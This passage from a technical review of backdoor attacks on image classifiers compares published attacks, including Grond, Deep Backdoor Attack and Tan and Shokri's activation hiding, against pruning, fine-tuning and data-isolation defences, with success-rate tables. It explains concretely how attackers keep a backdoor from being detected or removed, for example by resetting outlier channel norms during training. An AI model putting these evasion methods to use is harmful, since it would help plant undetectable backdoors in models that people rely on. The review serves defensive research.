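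Even in the deepest layer that Guan and colleagues plotted, the poisoned images were hardly more alike than clean ones, so the attack suppressed the similarity further than its design required. Patterns generated from deeper neurons were also harder to isolate, as the theory predicts.

To measure early fitting, they took the 10% of training images with the lowest loss after each of the first five epochs and recorded the highest share of poisoned images in any of the five sets, called the isolation precision. At a poison rate of 10%, a random draw would give 10%. Each cell below gives the ASR first and the isolation precision second.

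| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | German road signs | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.9% / 91.3% | 100.0% / 91.1% | 100.0% / 89.4% |
| Blend | 100.0% / 89.3% | 100.0% / 85.2% | 99.9% / 73.4% |
| WaNet | 99.7% / 71.9% | 100.0% / 67.9% | 100.0% / 67.3% |
| Feature collision | 100.0% / 64.0% | 99.4% / 64.1% | 96.2% / 27.0% |
| Deep Backdoor Attack | 98.7% / 25.4% | 100.0% / 1.3% | 100.0% / 11.0% |

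On CIFAR-10, the poisoned images were still over-represented among those with the lowest loss, at about 2.5 times the rate expected by chance. On the road signs, they were strongly under-represented, so the network fitted many clean images before them. On CIFAR-100, their share was close to chance on average but varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.6 percentage points.

The results against complete defences are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, ABL lowered the ASR from 96.1% to 42.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 5.6%, which is worse than guessing. ABL had probably isolated mostly clean images and then unlearned the main task. No defender would use the resulting network, so the attack defeated ABL but did not leave a working backdoor in a usable classifier. ABL did less damage on the road signs, where clean accuracy was 70.6% and the ASR was 15.8%.

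Another defence, neural attention distillation, trains the backdoored network to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself. The defence kept clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 92.7% but left the ASR at 97.6%, a clearer success for the attacker.

The attack still leaves false labels in the data, and Guan and colleagues propose a defence that uses them. With a network trained on clean data, the defender scores each image by how much a gradient step on it would lower its own loss. A ship labelled "airplane" produces a large gradient, and so a high score, because the clean network predicts a different class. Of the 10% of images with the highest scores, 90.4% were poisoned. The defence requires a clean network, which a defender with only suspect data doesn't have.

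### Adaptive attacks designed by defenders

ASD sorts images partly by how far their loss falls in one epoch. Gao and colleagues tested it against an attacker who tries to make this drop small. The attacker trains a clean network and adjusts a pattern until poisoned images produce small gradients in that network. The pattern covers the whole picture and changes each pixel value by at most 32/255, or about 13% of its range. ASD reduced the attack success rate from 99.8% without a defence to 1.4%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%.

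They also tried a pattern that moves the features of poisoned images towards those of real images from the target class. The ASD defense lowered its attack success rate from 99.9% to 1.5%.

Gao and colleagues explain both results mainly by poor transfer. The attacker tunes the pattern on one trained network, and a newly trained network has different weights, so the pattern may no longer produce small gradients or misleading features. But their comparison with ABL suggests that poor transfer can't be the whole explanation. With ABL, the ASR stayed above 99% at three of the four strengths they tried for the gradient-based trigger. Those networks were also newly trained, so the pattern transferred well enough to defeat one defence based on early learning.

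ASD may have held up because it doesn't rely only on how fast the network learns an image. A false label can reveal a poisoned image, even one the network would learn slowly. Gao and colleagues also credit the constantly changing pools of trusted and suspect images, and strong augmentation that may damage the trigger.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* describes three adaptive attacks on Trapping and Removing, a defense that confines the backdoor to a removable branch. Each attack adds its own faint changes to every poisoned image, altering each pixel value by at most 8/255.

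| Aim of the attack | ASR without the defence | ASR with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the attacker's network uncertain about poisoned images | 99.99% | 0% |
| Keep the branch from learning the backdoor | 99.84% | 0.01% |
| Keep the features of poisoned images close to those of the clean originals | 80.84% | 1.90% |

Zhu and colleagues again cite poor transfer. In the attack on the branch, for instance, the attacker kept the branch's ASR down to 55.59% in the attacker's own network, but when the defender trained a new network, the branch still learned the poisoned images first.

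If the triggers transfer this poorly, however, the attacks might have failed without any defence. The attacker adjusts the images while training a network on them for ten epochs, and the undefended figures appear to come from that network. In the attack based on uncertainty, that network's clean accuracy was 88.23%, while the same paper reports about 94% for ResNet-18s trained in the usual way. The missing control is an ordinary network trained from scratch on the finished images with no defence. The undefended network in the main ASD test had a clean accuracy of 94.8%, so that comparison doesn't have the same problem.

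Attacks can transfer well between architectures. Guan and colleagues generated patterns with each of three architectures and used them to attack all three. The ASR was above 98.5% in all nine combinations, and isolation precision stayed between 14% and 25%. Their patterns exploit features that many trained networks may share, while the adaptive attacks in the defence papers target the gradients, uncertainty or features of one network.

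The defenders designed these adaptive attacks themselves, and they had an interest in their defences surviving. Zhao and Wressnegger likewise ran their own adaptive test of HARVEY. A low ASR in such a test shows that the defence stopped the attack the defenders tried, but an independent attacker might find a better one. The attacks on ASD and on Trapping and Removing also use faint changes across the whole image, so they don't test these defences against a stamped patch that is learned slowly.

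### Concentration in a few channels

There is much less evidence that a data-only attacker can spread a patch backdoor over more channels. Adap-Patch might do so as a side effect, since the network has to combine the patch with the picture's content. After fine-pruning, its ASR was 99.5%, compared with 88.9% for the ordinary BadNets patch, and clean accuracy was about 81% for both. But fine-pruning barely worked against BadNets either, so the small difference is weak evidence of how many channels the backdoor used.

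Deep Backdoor Attack gives a stronger hint that a backdoor can share neurons with the main task. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning reduced clean accuracy from 85.2% to 31.8% while the ASR stayed at 97.5%. Pruning the least active neurons damaged the main task without removing enough of the backdoor to stop the attack. Shared neurons are plausible for this trigger because it is built from patterns that a clean network's deep neurons already respond to, but a stamped patch isn't built that way. The result also doesn't show that the backdoor occupied many channels, because a few active ones would survive fine-pruning just as well. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues tested ANP, CLP or RNP, which don't depend on the backdoor channels being inactive.

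### Do stronger attacks have to be learned faster?

Stronger attacks are not always learned faster, although Li and colleagues concluded from their loss curves that they are. Deep Backdoor Attack had an ASR of nearly 100% on the road signs, even though few of the images learned first were poisoned. An attacker may therefore not have to accept a lower ASR to escape ABL. In the same experiments, Refool, which uses a faint reflection as its trigger, showed the opposite combination, with an ASR of only 68.1% on CIFAR-10 but an isolation precision of 86.1%.

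The ASR is measured on the finished network, while isolation precision reflects the first few epochs of training. The two can therefore diverge when a network learns a rule slowly but still learns it completely by the end of training.

The claim holds up better when the trigger stays the same and only the poison rate changes, as in Li and colleagues' tests with the grid patch. In the formula above, the help that poisoned images give each other counts in proportion to the poison rate. For Deep Backdoor Attack on CIFAR-10, isolation precision rose from 2.3% at a 2% poison rate, roughly chance, to 25.4% at 10%. On the road signs, though, it fell from 2.8% to 1.3%, so even this pattern isn't universal. (The ASRs that Guan and colleagues list for the two datasets are identical at every poison rate from 2% to 8%, probably because of a copying error, so they can't show how attack strength changed.)

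Attackers are less able to make a stamped patch slower to learn or less distinct, because its fixed pixels make poisoned images alike from the first layers onward. Adap-Patch weakens this effect, but only at low poison rates and often with a lower attack success rate. Networks can still learn an ordinary patch slowly, as they did with a very small one in Wu and colleagues' tests.

Whole-image triggers can escape ABL even when they aren't designed to. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests with a ResNet-18 on German road signs, ABL reduced the attack success rate to 0.02% for a patch, but the rate was still 97.70% for Blend and 99.92% for WaNet.

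## Grond: spreading a backdoor across the network by controlling training

Attackers who control only the training data have had little success spreading a patch backdoor over more channels. An attacker who trains the model can also change the weights directly, for example by shrinking any channel that starts to stand out. Xu, Koffas and colleagues used this idea to build an attack called Grond, after finding that defences which change the weights could stop every earlier attack they tested.

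### Twelve attacks that leave traces in the weights

Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested 12 earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 and counted an attack as defeated if its ASR fell below 60%. Some of the attacks use triggers that are hard to see, and others keep the features of poisoned images close to those of clean ones. Each attack was defeated by at least one pruning or fine-tuning defence. FT-SAM, which shrinks unusually large weights, reduced the ASR of all 12 to below 24% on its own.

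Making the trigger inconspicuous didn't help the backdoor survive pruning. WaNet's faint warp had an average ASR of 2.59% across four pruning defences, compared with 33.90% for the visible BadNets patch. Xu, Koffas and colleagues suggest that a trigger which barely changes the pixels needs a stronger response inside the network to change the prediction, and so leaves clearer traces there.

### How Grond keeps channels from standing out

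Grond's trigger is a faint pattern added to the whole image, not a patch. The attacker computes it on a separate, clean network, adjusting the pattern until that network classifies images with the pattern as the target class. On CIFAR-10, it changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. The attacker adds the pattern only to training images from the target class and doesn't change their labels. At a 5% poison rate, this means altering half of the 5,000 bird images. Random noise of the same strength gave an ASR of 1.28%, so the attack depends on a pattern that networks already associate with birds.

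After each epoch, the attacker measures every channel with the norm that CLP uses to find backdoor channels. If a channel's norm is far above the average for its layer, the attacker resets the channel's weights to the layer's average. The network can relearn what the reset removed during further training, but the attacker again resets any channel whose norm grows too large, so the backdoor can last only if none of its channels has an unusually large norm.

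In the earlier ten-channel example, CLP with u = 2 removed the one outlier. If five of the ten channels instead have a norm of 1.0 and five have 1.4, the mean is still 1.2, but every norm is 0.2 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.2. The threshold is then 1.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.6, which is above every norm, so CLP removes nothing.

Making the five larger channels even larger wouldn't expose them, because with two groups of equal size, every channel is exactly one standard deviation from the mean, however wide the gap between the groups. To catch them, the defender would have to set u below 1, which would remove half the layer.

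Xu, Koffas and colleagues trained with a threshold of u = 3, the same value that CLP uses on CIFAR-10. The attacker therefore trained the network to pass CLP's test, so CLP's failure to remove the backdoor is weak evidence that the backdoor has spread. ANP and RNP identify backdoor channels in other ways, so their results are more informative.

### Grond against pruning and fine-tuning

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, Grond had an ASR of 98.04% and a clean accuracy of 93.43%. The ASR was 99.73% after fine-pruning, 94.01% after ANP, 87.89% after CLP and 85.22% after RNP. Clean accuracy stayed above 91% in all four cases.

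Xu, Koffas and colleagues also tried five defences that retrain the network. Besides plain fine-tuning and FT-SAM, these were:

- I-BAU, which searches for image changes that mislead the network and trains it to resist them;
- FST, which pushes the network away from its original features during fine-tuning;
- BTI-DBF(U), which reconstructs a possible trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

| Defence | BadNets: ASR | Grond: ASR | Grond: clean accuracy |
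|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 43.96% | 94.28% | 91.75% |
| FT-SAM | 2.84% | 80.07% | 92.02% |
| I-BAU | 97.48% | 93.92% | 90.39% |
| FST | 13.10% | 99.92% | 93.27% |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 13.12% | 99.00% | 91.88% |

I-BAU also failed against the ordinary patch, so we can learn little about the new training step from Grond's result against it. Against the other four, Grond did far better than BadNets. Even with much less poison, 250 images (0.5%), its ASR was 92.91% without a defence and at least 76.92% after each of the nine defences.

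To isolate the effect of the training step, Xu, Koffas and colleagues trained an InceptionNeXt on CIFAR-10 with and without it. FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 2.37% without the step but only to 92.02% with it. CLP left the ASR at about 97% either way, so the attack withstood CLP on this network even without the step.

The results on ImageNet200 are harder to attribute to the training step. The attacker poisoned half of the 1,300 stingray images, or 0.25% of the dataset. Grond's ASR was 94.11% without a defence, 95.05% after FT-SAM, 87.75% after I-BAU and 93.83% after CLP. For the BadNets patch, FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 2.21% and I-BAU reduced it to 26.06%.

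However, one of the 12 earlier attacks, AdvDoor, uses the same faint pattern as Grond without the special training. Its ASR on ImageNet200 was 98.90% after FT-SAM, 61.31% after I-BAU and 100% after CLP. The pattern may therefore explain much of Grond's success on this dataset. The CIFAR-10 finding about the 12 attacks also doesn't fully carry over to ImageNet200, since none of the three defences tested there brought AdvDoor's ASR below 60%.

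Grond works better in some settings than in others. On a DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, FT-SAM lowered its ASR to 16.91% or 23.88%, depending on which network the attacker had used to compute the pattern. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, two of whom had helped design Grond, reran the attack on ResNet-18s without a defence. Its ASR was 92.9% on CIFAR-10 at 5% poison, but 58.7% on CIFAR-100 at 0.7% and 60.2% on Imagenette, a small set of larger photographs, at 5%.

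### Whether the backdoor really spreads

To check whether the backdoor had spread, Xu, Koffas and colleagues removed the channels with the highest TAC, which are those that respond most strongly to the trigger. This lowered clean accuracy, which did not happen with BadNets. They conclude that Grond spreads its backdoor across many channels.

Another possible explanation is that Grond's pattern resembles features of the target class, so the channels that respond to it probably also help the network recognise real birds. Removing those channels would hurt clean accuracy even if there were only a few.

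Xu, Koffas and colleagues also found no channels with an exceptionally high TAC in Grond, unlike in the earlier attacks. Tajalli and colleagues confirm that Grond generally has a low TAC and low CLP norms, while patches and blended triggers score high on both. They report the highest value in each case, so a low value means that no single channel stands out, but it doesn't measure how many channels carry the backdoor.

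### Adding the training step to a stamped patch

In the experiment most relevant to stamped patches, Xu, Koffas and colleagues added the same training step to BadNets and other earlier attacks, then applied ANP. The step raised every attack's ASR after ANP. BadNets was among the attacks that gained most, although the size of its gain is shown only in a chart. WaNet, Input-aware and BPP gained little. Without a defence, the step generally had little effect on clean accuracy or the ASR.

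An attacker who controls training can therefore make a stamped patch harder to remove with ANP, the only one of the four pruning methods that had removed the ordinary patch with little loss of clean accuracy.

It is still unclear whether the patch backdoor spreads over more channels. The few high-TAC channels seen in ordinary BadNets networks might have disappeared, but Xu, Koffas and colleagues don't plot TAC for BadNets with the step added. ANP could also fail because the backdoor has moved to channels that the main task needs, as in the pruning-aware attack on fine-pruning, or because the backdoor's channels have become less sensitive to weight changes.

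The paper also does not report how BadNets with the added step fares against FT-SAM. Results for a variant of Grond that relabels its poisoned images, as BadNets does, give some reason to doubt that the modified BadNets would survive. FT-SAM lowered this variant's ASR from 100% to 0% at a 5% poisoning rate, but the ASR after FT-SAM was 46.97% at 1% and 99.04% at 0.5%. Relabelling may therefore make the backdoor easier to remove when many images carry the trigger.

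Controlling training seems to matter. Xu, Koffas and colleagues tried to get a similar effect from the data alone by also adding the pattern to some images in other classes. Their best version had an ASR of 90.78% without a defence, but CLP lowered it to 5.84%.

### Hiding a white square from activation-based defences

In an earlier attack that used an actual stamped patch, Tan and Shokri (*Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, 2019) put a white 4×4 square in the bottom-right corner of 5% of the training images. They then trained the network to hide the square's effect on its hidden activations.

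One version targets the pruning method from *Neural Cleanse*, which first removes the neurons that change most when the trigger is added. The attacker finds these neurons in an ordinary backdoored network and retrains the network so that they carry the same signal at a much smaller scale. For example, suppose the square raises a neuron's output from 0 to 10, and the next layer multiplies that output by 1. If the output instead rises only to 0.01 and the next layer multiplies it by 1,000, the next layer still receives 10, even though the neuron's activation hardly changes.

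In a DenseNet that classifies road signs, pruning removed the ordinary backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points. After the attack, pruning removed neurons that the main task needed, so clean accuracy fell sharply while the ASR rose. A low TAC therefore does not show that a backdoor has spread, because the same few neurons can carry it with smaller activations.

The other version trains a second network to detect from the hidden activations whether an image carries the square. The classifier learns to make this second network fail while still giving stamped images the target label. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-19, pruning removed the ordinary backdoor with almost no loss of clean accuracy. With this version, pruning reduced clean accuracy to 20% before it removed the backdoor.

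However, pruning also failed against the ordinary backdoor in two of the four combinations of network and dataset, and Tan and Shokri left those two out of their pruning comparison.

The attack also protected the poisoned data from spectral signatures, a defence that deletes training images with unusual activations. On CIFAR-10 with the VGG-19, this defence left 2.4% of the stamped images in the dataset under the ordinary attack and 46.9% under the new one. After retraining on the remaining data, the ASR was 1.5% for the ordinary attack and 97.3% for the new one. But the defender in this test used activations from the attacker's network. A defender who has the dataset could train a new network on it and use that network's activations instead. The attacker's training would then offer no protection, and the result should be close to that for the ordinary attack.

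### Training the backdoor first and clean images second

Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) train the network in two stages in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*. The network first learns the main task and the backdoor together, with a method that favours weights where small changes barely raise the loss. It then trains on clean images alone, with small steps and usually a penalty for forgetting what it learned in the first stage. The second stage imitates the fine-tuning a defender might do later.

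With a 3×3 coloured patch on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, FT-SAM lowered the ASR of an ordinary BadNets attack to 2.50% but left the two-stage version at 100%. Without the special method in the first stage, the ASR after FT-SAM was between 2.84% and 13.6%, so the second stage alone wasn't enough to withstand FT-SAM.

Pham and colleagues also pruned filters one by one in the last layers of three convolutional networks. They report that the two-stage BadNets attack was generally more resistant to this pruning than the ordinary one. They attribute the resistance to weights that are less sensitive to change, an explanation that doesn't require the backdoor to occupy more channels. ANP detects this kind of sensitivity, so the attack might make ANP less effective too, but they didn't include ANP in their pruning test.

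### Using a direction the network already has

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the observation that any network able to tell ships from trucks must already have a direction in its activations that separates them. The attacker strengthens such a direction by changing the weights of the final layer, then computes an image pattern that pushes ships along it. Here a "channel" means a direction across many activations, not one output map of a convolutional layer.

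The pattern made a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 classify 93% of ships as trucks, compared with 33% before the change. Clean accuracy fell from 94% to 91%. The attack success rate was 93% after pruning, 92% after limiting the size of the weights, and 85% after adding random noise to the weights. Neural Cleanse didn't detect the backdoor.

The method also worked on vision transformers, but changing the weights sometimes added little. The pattern for making the model label automobiles as trucks worked 91% of the time in the clean transformer and 95% of the time after its weights were changed.

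Eggen and colleagues conjecture that nobody could reliably tell such a network from a clean one by examining its weights. Earlier researchers proved a similar result for very simple random networks, under standard cryptographic assumptions. That proof doesn't cover trained networks, and the conjecture assumes that the defender cannot train a clean network for comparison. The trigger is also computed to fit the chosen direction, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could hide an arbitrary white square this way.

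### What different defenders can still detect

A user who has only the finished weights and a few clean images is the least able to defend against Grond. Xu, Koffas and colleagues trained 20 Grond networks at each of three poison rates and ran five backdoor detectors on them. At 5% poison, Neural Cleanse flagged five of the 20 networks, and no other detector flagged more. At 0.5%, it flagged one. The user can still apply FT-SAM without knowing whether the network has a backdoor. This would have worked on the DenseNet-121 but not on the ResNet-18.

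A defender who has the training data can use confusion training, which trains a network on the suspect data together with randomly labelled clean images. This disrupts what the network learns about ordinary pictures but leaves the link between trigger and target class intact, so an image is suspect if the network still predicts its given label. The method caught every BadNets image at all five poison rates tested, down to 150 poisoned images.

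At a 5% poisoning rate, it also found 2,499 of the 2,500 Grond images and wrongly flagged 671 clean ones. But at 2.5%, it found only 115 of 1,250 and wrongly flagged 7,220 clean ones. In any case, an attacker who supplies only finished weights doesn't need to hand over the poisoned data.

A defender can also check images as they reach the network. IBD-PSC, a detector that checks whether a prediction stays the same when the network's weights change, caught every BadNets image but none of the Grond images at a 5% poisoning rate. It wrongly flagged 7.90% of clean images in the BadNets test and 10.33% in the Grond test.

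Abad and colleagues describe Grond as stealthy in its images, features and weights. Tajalli and colleagues disagree about the images. By their measures, attacks like Grond that keep the original labels change the picture more than most others. A stamped patch is even easier to notice, because the attacker's training step changes only the network and leaves the white square visible in every triggered picture.
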